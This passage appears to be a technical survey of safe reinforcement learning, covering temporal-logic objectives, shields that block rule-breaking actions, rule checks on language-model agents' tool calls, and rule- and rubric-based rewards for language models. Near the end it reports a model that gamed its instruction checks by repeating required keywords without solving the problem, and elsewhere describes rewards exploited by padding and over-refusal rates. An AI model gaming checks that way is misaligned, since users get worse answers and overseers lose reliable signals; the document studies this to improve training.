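In longer tasks, the agent also has to determine when to move from one part to the next, which it can do without a clock. One version of the policy stores the lowest safety score so far and moves on as soon as waiting can't improve the result. Another stores only whether it has already moved on, which takes a single bit but may delay the change. For a task such as "always eventually lobby AND always eventually mailroom", the agent keeps alternating between the two rooms.

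They prove that these policies are optimal after any history, including one in which the agent has already made mistakes. The proof assumes that each action has a fixed result, that the values are exact, and that each proposition's score takes only finitely many values, such as true or false. It covers a wide range of formulas but excludes some, such as those of the form "always (p₁ OR eventually (p₂ AND eventually p₃))". A building manager could easily need this form, for example to require that whenever mail arrives, the robot eventually picks it up and later delivers it.

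The values can also filter another policy's actions. The filter lets an action through if the agent could still satisfy the formula afterwards, and otherwise substitutes the best available action. This keeps the task possible but doesn't ensure that the agent completes it. In the two-state example, the filter would let the agent stay in state 0 forever, since success remains possible after every step. The filter does ensure success if every "until" in the formula has a deadline, as So and colleagues prove. This includes every "eventually", which is a kind of "until".

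They demonstrated the filter on a small drone whose policy tried only to reach a worksite. Without a filter, or with one that enforced only safety, the drone crashed or got stuck. With the filter for the whole formula, it completed the task. The formula had a deadline for reaching the worksite but none for the other visits, so the theorem about deadlines doesn't cover this success.

### What an agent can learn from limited experience

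Real agents have to estimate their values from experience. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies when a limited amount of experience is enough. An engineer chooses an acceptable error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. The learning algorithm must find a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within that error of the best possible. The amount of experience it needs may depend only on these two numbers and the size of the environment.

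They prove that such an algorithm exists only for formulas that are decidable within a fixed number of steps. "Reach the office within ten steps" qualifies, because after ten steps the answer is known. "Eventually office" and "always NOT gallery" don't qualify, because a robot that hasn't reached the office may still get there, and one that has stayed out of the gallery may still go in. The coffee-or-mail task uses both "eventually" and "always" without a deadline, so no algorithm can offer this guarantee for it.

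A door with two buttons shows why. Each press of the first button has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door, and each press of the second has the same chance of jamming it for good. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that keeps pressing the first button is certain to open the door eventually, while one that keeps pressing the second never will. But after 1,000 presses, there is a 99.9% chance that the robot has seen no effect from either button and can't tell them apart. No fixed amount of experience is enough for an algorithm to handle every such door, because the chance per press can always be smaller.

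A deadline removes the difficulty. If the door has to open within 50 presses, even the best policy succeeds only 0.005% of the time, so choosing the wrong button lowers the chance of success by at most 0.005 percentage points. Discounting works like a gradual deadline, because rewards in the distant future count very little. An agent can therefore have this kind of guarantee for a discounted reward that encodes the formula, but not for the formula itself.

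The theorem does not rule out algorithms that find the best policy after unlimited experience. It also depends on rare random events; in a finite deterministic environment, the robot would learn what each button does by pressing it once.

In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) recover a guarantee by letting the amount of experience depend on one more number, the ε-recurrence time. It measures how quickly a policy settles into the behaviour that decides whether it satisfies the formula. The experience their algorithm needs grows only polynomially with this time and the other quantities.

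The robot needs to press the right button about three million times to have a 95% chance of opening the door, so the recurrence time is very long and the guarantee requires a very large amount of experience. An engineer needs an upper limit on the recurrence time to know in advance when training can stop. In an unfamiliar environment, that limit is an assumption about how rare the decisive events can be.

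## Blocking actions that would break a rule: shields

An agent that learns a rule from rewards may break it many times during training, and afterwards too if its learned values contain errors. A shield blocks actions that would break the rule, and its guarantee depends on a model of the environment, not on what the agent has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning by adapting a method for correcting other control systems while they run.

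### From a formula to a set of permitted actions

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent controls the valve and learns to save energy, while the shield enforces the rules. Constructing the shield takes five steps:

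1. Write the rules as a safety formula and translate it into an automaton. A violation of a safety formula, such as "always below 100 litres", shows up after finitely many steps. "Eventually office" is not a safety formula, since no finite path violates it.
2. List how the environment can respond to each action. This model needs no probabilities. It can be coarse, as long as it includes everything that can really happen.
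3. Combine the automaton and the model, so that each combined state records both the water level and how long the valve has kept its setting. The tank has 602 combined states.
4. Mark every state that breaks a rule. Then mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat until there is nothing left to mark. From any unmarked state, the agent can keep the rules for ever, however the environment responds.
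5. In each unmarked state, permit the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state, and block the rest.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone flying near a building while the wind can push any move towards it. A procedure first marks the cells from which the wind can force the drone into the building in one step, then those from which it can do so in two or three. They explain that this marking takes time proportional to the size of the model.

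Because of this marking, a shield, unlike Safe-Comp, can act long before a violation. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, and a shield makes it do so.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action and that the agent never breaks the formula, provided the model covers everything the environment can do. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible: it blocks an action only if the action would risk a violation in some environment that fits the model. That action may still be harmless in the real environment, so a coarser model leads to more unnecessary blocking.

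### Why separate shields can lead into a dead end

Suppose a one-way corridor leads the delivery robot to a junction, where it cannot stop or reverse. Turning left takes it into the gallery, which rule 1 forbids, and turning right takes it into the mailroom, which rule 2 forbids.

| Shield | Entering the corridor | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 alone | permitted | only right permitted |
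| Rule 2 alone | permitted | only left permitted |
| Both shields, built separately | permitted | nothing permitted |
| One shield for "rule 1 AND rule 2" | blocked | the robot never gets there |

From the junction, the robot can obey either rule on its own forever, so neither separate shield keeps it out of the corridor. Combining separately learned skills with AND failed for the same reason. A shield built for both rules marks the junction as unsafe during construction, because every action there breaks one of the rules. It therefore blocks the step that leads to the junction.

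The water tank has the same problem. Measured in whole litres, these are the levels at which each shield lets the agent change the valve:

| Rules in the shield | Opening the valve | Closing the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Level rules alone | up to 97 litres | down to 2 litres |
| Valve rule alone | at any level | at any level |
| All rules together | up to 93 litres | down to 4 litres |

An open valve can add 2 litres a second for three seconds, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the tank to 100. Both separate shields would permit opening it. But two seconds later, with the tank at 98 litres, the level rules would require the valve to close and the valve rule would require it to stay open.

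An engineer therefore has to build the shield from the conjunction of all the rules, which makes the model larger. If each of ten rules has three memory states, there can be 59,049 combinations of them for every state of the environment.

Deadlines can also conflict. Suppose the delivery robot has 20 minutes to visit both a charger six minutes to the east and the lobby five minutes to the west. A shield that checked each deadline separately would let the robot explore where it is for 14 minutes before leaving. But visiting both takes at least 16 minutes, five to reach the lobby and 11 to go from there to the charger, so the robot has to leave within four minutes.

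Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, handle such cases by finding one order in which the robot can complete all the tasks. They then calculate a safety margin for each task:

margin = time left − worst-case distance along the route / (top speed − largest disturbance)

If a target can move, the worst-case distance includes how far it could travel in the meantime. During learning, a controller corrects the agent's movements so that the smallest margin never falls below zero. The method requires knowing the largest possible disturbance and each target's top speed. It also assumes that the robot, unlike a car, can immediately move in any direction.

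### What a risk threshold promises

Ruling out every possible violation is often too strict. With the delivery robot's unreliable motor, for example, a shield would have to block both moves from the kitchen. Könighofer and colleagues describe a common alternative, which permits an action if:

lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps, after this action ≤ ε

Here ε is the threshold and h is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. If it looked ahead without limit, even a tiny risk at each step would make a violation almost certain, so the shield would again block nearly everything.

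The guarantee is considerably weaker because the shield checks only the lowest achievable risk. In an example from the same article, an agent chooses between two actions at each of four steps. Action A is safe, and action B causes a violation 10% of the time. With a threshold of 10%, the shield permits B at every step, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that always chooses B causes a violation in 34% of runs, although every action passed the check.

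In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) looked for shields that limit the risk over a whole run. Markov decision processes (MDPs) are the standard model of an environment in which actions have random results. They prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can enforce the limit without restricting some safe policy.

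The proof also applies to the delivery robot. Suppose a lift takes it to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. Each floor has a shortcut that always breaks the rule and a detour that never does, and the probability of breaking the rule must not exceed 50%. A robot that would take the shortcut on only one of the floors stays within this limit. But when a robot on floor 1 chooses the shortcut, the shield has no information about what it would have done on floor 2. If the shield permits both shortcuts, a robot that always takes them will break the rule every time, but if it blocks either one, it interferes with a robot that would have stayed within the limit.

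The example also shows that merging two safe shields can produce an unsafe one. One shield might permit only the shortcut on floor 1 and the other only the shortcut on floor 2, and each would keep to the 50% limit. A merged shield that permits whatever either of them permits would allow a violation in every run.

Heck and colleagues settle for shields that enforce the limit and cannot permit any more policies without breaking it. They work towards such a shield gradually, at first permitting only the safest actions. After each run, the shield starts to permit the choices it has just blocked, provided the riskiest behaviour it would then allow stays within the limit. It can't add them during a run, because the robot could then take its shortcut on whichever floor it reached.

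The table shows results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard for safety. The first number is the probability of a violation, and the number in brackets is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

| Task and limit | No shield | Threshold on each action | No risk permitted | Heck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 47.9% (100%) | 0% (77%) | 1.0% (79%) |
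| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) |
| Delivery drone, 20% | 24.0% | 24.0% (100%) | 0% (21%) | 16.0% (54%) |

In each of these tasks, the threshold on individual actions either had no effect or blocked as much as a shield that permits no risk. The new shield stayed within the limit every time. The gain in freedom was substantial for the drone but negligible for power management. The shield could check more than 700 choices a second, but building it requires knowing every probability in the model exactly.

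### Shields when the probabilities are unknown

Engineers can estimate the probabilities from samples, but a shield built on estimates inherits their errors. If the robot drives past the vase 100 times without slipping, the estimated probability of slipping is zero, so the shield would permit the manoeuvre under any limit. But a standard 95% confidence interval for that probability extends up to 3.6%, and after 1,000 drives without a slip it still extends up to 0.4%.

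Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield for every environment that fits such intervals. They also require the agent to plan its risk. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the overall limit. With each action, it declares a budget for every state that might come next, and the shield permits the choice if:

average budget of the next state, under the worst probabilities in the intervals ≤ current budget

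A state that breaks the rule always has a budget of 1. In the four-step example, an agent with a budget of 10% can choose B once. The 10% chance of a violation uses up the whole budget, so the next state's budget must be zero and the shield blocks B from then on.

The declarations also solve the two-floor problem. Before the lift moves, the robot can declare budgets of 1 for floor 1 and 0 for floor 2, which average 50%. It may then take the shortcut on floor 1 but not on floor 2. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, because their shields receive no such declaration.

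Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe in every environment that fits the intervals. If the shield's risk values are exact, it also permits a policy that earns as much reward as the best policy that is safe in all of those environments. When the shield uses a simplified model, this second result also requires each history in that model to correspond to a single history in the real environment. The guarantees hold in the true environment with the chosen confidence, 95% in the experiments.

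The method requires transitions sampled from earlier runs or a simulator, and a finite model of everything that matters for safety. Samples alone cannot prove that an event is impossible, so the engineer must also know either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability a possible transition can have.

In tests on media streaming, a grid with bombs and a version of Pacman, shields built from point estimates often missed the required safety level with small or moderate samples. The robust shields met it, but they couldn't be built with too little data, and with slightly more they reduced reward. The agents needed up to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The theorems are stronger evidence for safety than these measurements, because each evaluation had only 15 runs and a single failure changes its result by almost seven percentage points.

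*RECREG* handles risk more simply. It divides the risk limit among the steps of a run, and permits an action if taking it and then following the backup policy carries less risk than that step's share. The shares add up to no more than the limit, so the whole run stays within it. The drawback is that some of the allowed risk can go unused. With an equal split in the four-step example, each step gets 2.5%, so the agent can never choose B, even though choosing it once would be acceptable.

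The framework has three versions, and only one of them is safe from the start of training. That version needs the exact probabilities. Another estimates them from experience, and its theorem requires the agent to visit every pair of state and action a number of times that grows with:

(H / ε′)² × number of states

H is the number of steps within which an unsafe action's risk becomes apparent, and ε′ is the allowed estimation error. With H = 20, ε′ = 0.01 and 100 states, this comes to 400 million visits per pair, not counting a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. The guarantee applies only after the agent has made these visits. The remaining version learns the risks without a model, and its guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

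In the experiments, the two versions that weren't given the probabilities in advance reached the required safety in nearly all the small environments, with far less experience than the theorem requires, but engineers can't rely on this in a new environment. An extension to games with image inputs uses a neural network to predict what will happen, so its safety depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

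The table compares what each shield requires in advance, apart from correct labels, which all of them need.

| Shield | What must be known | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | every possible response to each action | no violation |
| Threshold on each action | the probability of each response | little risk if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards |
| Heck and colleagues | the probability of each response | limited risk over the whole run |
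| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | a finite safety model, and the possible transitions or their smallest probability | limited risk, with a chosen confidence |
| *RECREG*, exact | the probability of each response | limited risk from the start of training |
| *RECREG*, estimated | how soon unsafe actions reveal their risk | limited risk with high probability, after enough visits |
| *RECREG*, without a model | how soon unsafe actions reveal their risk | limited risk once learning has converged |

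### What shields cost

A strict shield can reduce reward. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a parcel in gusty wind, using shields that looked 20 steps ahead and had thresholds of 0, 3% and 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept a little further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around them and earned less reward. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with the two shields that permitted some risk than with no shield or the strictest one.

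A shield that permits more can also be harder to learn with. *RECREG* compares its exact version with ProbShield, another method, in which the agent divides its remaining risk among the possible next states. In theory, ProbShield loses no reward, while *RECREG* leaves some of the permitted risk unused. But *RECREG* earned more reward in all four test environments, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid with bombs. This is probably because an agent using ProbShield has to learn to choose a risk budget for every possible next state as well as an action.

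Building the model is often what takes the most work. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding is not widely used because it requires expertise in formal methods and substantial engineering. Their software lets engineers add a shield to ordinary training code in a few lines. Engineers still have to describe the environment in a specialised modelling language, decide which details matter for safety, and translate each observation into a state of the model. For one family of grid worlds, the software does all of this automatically.

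The software stores every state separately, which limits it to small environments. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more. If no action in a state meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's software permits the least risky ones. The agent can then continue, but its action in that state does not meet the threshold.

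An agent may also come to depend on its shield. Suppose a shield keeps the delivery robot out of the gallery by replacing "clockwise" with "anticlockwise" in the kitchen. If the robot credits the result to the action it proposed, both actions end up with a Q-value of 0.729. The robot then has no reason to stop proposing "clockwise", and it will drive into the gallery if someone switches the shield off.

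Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalising the agent for each blocked proposal, which teaches it to avoid unsafe actions without ever carrying them out. They point out that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training, with or without the penalty. An agent given a list of safe actions beforehand also needs the shield after training, because a neural network can assign a high value to an action it has never tried.

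In most of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, agents with shields learned faster than those without, partly because they didn't waste time on failures. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score. But Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states can help an agent learn its task, so a restrictive shield may hinder learning.

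### Rule checks on the tool calls of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, for example to run code, edit a file or send a payment. *AgentSpec* (2025) is a small language for writing rules about such actions, with versions for agents that run code, control robots or drive cars. A rule has three parts, as in this example:

- Event: the agent is about to make a payment.
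- Condition: the amount is more than €500.
- Enforcement: ask the user to confirm.

Like a shield, the check works regardless of what the language model has learned. If every payment has to pass through it, no single payment above €500 can go ahead without the enforcement step. That step can block the payment, which is certain to stop it, or ask the user to confirm it, which relies on the user's attention. *AgentSpec* also lets a rule make the agent examine its own behaviour, but this relies on the same model that proposed the action.

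The rule in the example checks each call separately, so two payments of €400 both pass. An engineer can fix this by keeping a running total, which gives the check a memory like that of an automaton. But a memory records only what has already happened. If the agent signs up for a free trial that turns into a €900 subscription a month later, the payment at sign-up is €0 and the total doesn't change. The agent makes no call when the later charge occurs, so nothing triggers the rule.

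Two such rules can create the same dead end as the robot's corridor. Suppose a customer database must never be offline for more than ten minutes, and must never go back online before the agent has verified its backup. Verification takes an hour. Neither rule forbids taking the database offline, so the check permits it. Ten minutes later, the agent must bring the database back online to obey the first rule, but doing so would break the second because the backup is still unverified.

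A shield would have blocked the first step only if its model included the time needed for verification. An engineer could write that model by hand for a database with a few states, such as online, offline and verified. Writing one for an agent that can run arbitrary code is much harder, because the model would have to cover everything the code might do.

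## Rules as rewards for language models

A check on tool calls can stop a payment, but many rules for a language model concern the wording of its replies, such as "refuse without lecturing the user" or "answer in under 200 words". Developers often train models to follow such rules by rewarding replies that comply.

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward comes at the end of the reply and depends on a grader. The grader can be a short program for a rule like a word limit, but for "the reply contains an apology" it is usually a second language model that answers yes or no.

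In a common training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward of this reply − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four replies earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. The formula that turns the grader's verdicts into a reward therefore affects how many prompts the model can learn from.

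### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used this approach to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse. The chatbot should refuse to give criminal advice but answer questions that only sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

They broke the safety policy into propositions about a reply, such as "refuses", "is judgmental" and "complies", because language models judge narrow propositions like these more accurately than they apply a whole policy. Rules then rank the combinations. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the rule for an ideal reply, slightly simplified, is "refuses AND NOT judgmental AND NOT complies". A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a reply that complies is unacceptable.

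The reward takes three steps to compute:

1. The grader, a language model, estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
2. For each class of reply (such as ideal, less good or unacceptable), the system multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescales the results across the classes.
3. It multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds them all to a helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences.

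To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies of known quality for each prompt. For every pair, the better reply's total should exceed the worse one's by at least 1, and the fitting procedure minimises the shortfall:

loss = max(0, 1 + total for the worse reply − total for the better reply)

This takes a few minutes on a laptop because each type of request has only about 20 weights. People labelled just 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

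The product in step 2 is a soft AND, but step 3 is a weighted sum, so the total reward is not a conjunction. Suppose the weights add 3 points for an ideal refusal and subtract 3 for an unacceptable reply. If the helpfulness model scores the unacceptable reply 7 points higher, that reply gets the higher total reward, by 1 point. Fitting the weights corrects such cases among the generated examples, but during training the language model may find replies unlike any of those examples.

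Human evaluators compared three versions of the chatbot:

| Training data | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

Human ratings produced the safest model but also the most unnecessary refusals. The model trained with rule-based rewards was somewhat less safe but avoided most of those refusals. Its combined score was higher than the helpfulness-only model's, but the difference could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8 points. The difference between these two models was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where 69% of the helpfulness-only model's replies had no unsafe content, compared with 96% with rule-based rewards and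 almost 100% with human ratings.

### Sums, gates and all-or-nothing rewards

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers extended this idea to open-ended tasks such as medical advice by using a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply satisfies. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

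Suppose a rubric for a medical question has one essential criterion, "tells the user to go to hospital", and four minor ones. Reply X meets only the four minor criteria, Y meets the essential criterion and one minor one, and Z meets all five.

| Reward | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria satisfied | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share, if the essential criterion holds; otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

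The last row is a gated reward, which ranks Y above X and still gives a higher score to responses that improve on Y. A weighted sum ranks Y above X only if the essential criterion weighs more than three times as much as each minor one.

Criteria that are harder to satisfy also need more weight. Suppose a model can aim either for an essential criterion that it satisfies 30% of the time or for an easy one that it always satisfies. The essential criterion must weigh more than 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times as much to be worth pursuing. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) finds a threshold of this form in a simplified model, where GRPO needed a weight ratio of about 3.9.

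Even with equal weights, criteria can have unequal influence. Many systems use the grader's confidence as the score, calculated as the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". If this score typically rises by 30 when a reply satisfies one criterion and by 10 when it satisfies another, the first has three times the influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average rise of 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Rescaling the scores to equalise the rises reduced the share of groups in the correct order from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with small rises. Capping how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two replies worked better.

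Researchers have designed several kinds of gate:

- *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by the yes-or-no verdicts on its anti-cheating criteria, so one violation reduces the reward to zero.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a reply fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two.
- *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses a softer gate, a smoothed geometric mean, so a very low score on a basic requirement greatly reduces the reward without removing it entirely.
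- *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) gives each criterion its own prerequisites. An explanation of a diagnosis, for instance, should earn little if the diagnosis is wrong.

*ScopeIF* (2026) gives partial credit without a gate. A reply that fully satisfies m of n constraints earns at least m/n and less than (m + 1)/n, depending on how close it comes to satisfying the others. A reply that fully satisfies more of the constraints therefore always earns more, regardless of near misses.

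### What happens when only the reward formula changes

No single formula is best across the experiments that compare them. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model with three rewards and then measured how often it satisfied every criterion of a prompt.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
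| Before training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Share of criteria | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Half of each | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |

(The paper gives 55.7% as the last average, but the three scores in that row average 52.8%.) The all-or-nothing reward did best overall, but He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and rewarding the share of criteria met did much better on instructions from earlier turns.

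*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with three smaller models. Its evaluation also counted only replies that satisfied every constraint, but rewarding the share of constraints satisfied during training beat an all-or-nothing reward in 17 of 21 comparisons. The margin was 1.5 points or less in all but one of those 17. One likely reason is that weaker models rarely satisfy every constraint. If a reply has a 1% chance of doing so, 92% of groups of eight replies contain no success, and the all-or-nothing reward is zero for every reply in those groups.

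Their own method keeps the all-or-nothing reward but changes the instruction. If a reply satisfies three of five constraints, the method deletes the other two from the prompt and trains on the reply as a success. Similarly, an agent in the Boolean task algebra learns the way to a purple square while training on "blue". Their method beat both rewards in all 21 comparisons.

A small programming task shows how each reward can fail. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple policy to complete a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each number from 1 to 60 was a separate check. Only 33 is a multiple of both, so a program that fails only on that number passes 59 of the 60 checks.

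When the reward was the share of checks passed, the policy's programs passed 98.07% of checks on average partway through training, but had only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. By the end of training, one run in five had learned the task. The all-or-nothing reward never worked, because only about one in 2.8 million possible programs is correct and the policy tried only 512,000.

Yamashita and colleagues instead rank one program above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. A program that gets 33 right but other numbers wrong therefore doesn't rank below one that fails only on 33. All five runs succeeded after about 100,000 programs. The method also succeeded completely more often than the ordinary rewards did on practical coding tasks and in instruction following.

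The most detailed comparison is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rubrics for medical advice and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

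| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter replies | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, joined with AND in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score from the grader | 36.7 | 34.9 |

When the criteria were combined in a weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. Joining the same criteria with AND within groups recovered about a third of that loss. Each group corresponds to a stage of medical care and counts only if the reply satisfies all its criteria. A failure clause cancels a group's credit if the reply has a specific fault, such as delaying urgent care.

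The reason was visible before training. Adding the name of a relevant item to a reply, with no explanation, raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. With AND groups, adding a name no longer raised the reward. In an AND group, improving one criterion raises the reward in proportion to the probability that the reply satisfies all the others.

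The improvement did not depend on AND, though. Partial credit for each group of criteria gave an appropriateness of 36.3, and a single overall score did as well as the groups. None of these rewards scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. When all the criteria were in one group, every reply received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of replies, which is the usual drawback of all-or-nothing rewards. No version regained the untrained model's appropriateness, partly because the model could still get more reward by adding material for another group of criteria.

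Two other experiments favour gates over sums. In *H²R* (2026), a model learning mathematics received a reward of 0 for a wrong final answer and between 0.6 and 1 for a right one, depending on its reasoning. Accuracy was 45.7% with this gate, 41.3% with a softer gate and 39.1% with none. Those figures match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the differences may be only a few problems. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) used a rubric to reject whole groups of replies before training on them, which worked better than adding the rubric score to the reward. In a paragraph-revision task, the model trained on the combined reward stopped making revisions.

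### Several instructions at once

Small error rates add up when a prompt contains many instructions. If a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all ten only 60% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 satisfied all the criteria 86.9% of the time on the complex prompts in He and colleagues' test, which average 7.4 criteria each. If failures are independent, that corresponds to a success rate of about 98% per criterion.

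Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied constraints that a program can check, such as "use at most ten sentences". They gave five models, with 8 to 405 billion parameters, prompts with up to five constraints each. The models satisfied all of a prompt's constraints in 6% to 26% of cases. Of these successes, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five. If there were equally many prompts for each number of constraints, the models succeeded 27 times as often with one constraint as with five.

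They then trained models on such prompts, with a reward that adds up the satisfied constraints. They tested the models on IFEval, whose 25 kinds of constraint also appeared in training, and on IFBench, which has 58 new kinds. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench.

Training with combinations of up to five or six constraints gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval has at most three per prompt and IFBench at most two. The training carried over unevenly to constraints it did not include. Leaving out all constraints on length or keywords clearly lowered the IFEval score, while leaving out those on capital letters or formatting hardly mattered. A model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range.

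Unlike the StructLTL experiments with simulated robots, these tests do not isolate new combinations of familiar constraints.

The best models still failed often in late 2025. Across all of He and colleagues' prompts, GPT-5 satisfied every criterion 77.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 74.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet 63.8%. Newer models have replaced all three, so the best of late 2026 probably score higher.

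### "Do not mention X"

A NOT is easy to add to a reward, because the system only has to reverse the grader's verdict, but language models have more trouble following a NOT in an instruction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes tests from 2023 in which models such as GPT-3 often ignored negation, and larger models did so more than smaller ones unless they had been trained to follow instructions. It also cites a 2026 audit in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when the negation was compound.

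Recent models still make such mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked open and commercial models ordinary questions and their negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same in 37% to 71% of cases, for example "Madrid". They found components in the models that suppress the original answer and promote a preferred alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". If the suppression is too weak, the model still gives the original answer. They therefore trained models to shift their preferences further when they were more confident in the original answer, which reduced the failures.

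*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies orders to avoid a word, which differ slightly from negated questions, and finds partial suppression there too. Telling a model not to use a word makes the model less likely to use it, which suggests that the model has understood the instruction, but the word may still appear.

*Don't Say It!* (2026) applies the ban in other places, using the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. It forbids these words by listing them in the prompt, by blocking their tokens as the model writes, or by suppressing the concepts in the model's internal representations. Blocking tokens works like a shield, but it covers only the listed tokens, so the model can still use a synonym.

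Targeted training can greatly improve performance on negated instructions, at least for robots. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, it raised a real robot's success rate on these instructions from 12.4% to 88.8%, with a similar gain in simulation.

A reward for NOT also needs a positive task beside it, because an empty reply satisfies every "do not mention" rule. Some rubric formulas give points for each fault that a reply avoids. With three wanted features and one fault, all weighted equally, an empty reply would earn a quarter of the maximum score. It would earn zero if the formula subtracted points for faults but gave none for avoiding them.

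### Passing the checks with a worse answer

Pyatkin and colleagues document an extreme case of a model that learned to satisfy the checks instead of the user. The prompt was a word problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. It asked for the most profitable discount and added four constraints:

- Use the word "interview" at least five times.
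- Write at least 972 words.
- Include the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder".
- Highlight at least six sections.

The model kept repeating the five required words in bold and never attempted the problem. A reply like this passes all four checks if it is long enough, because none of them tests the answer.

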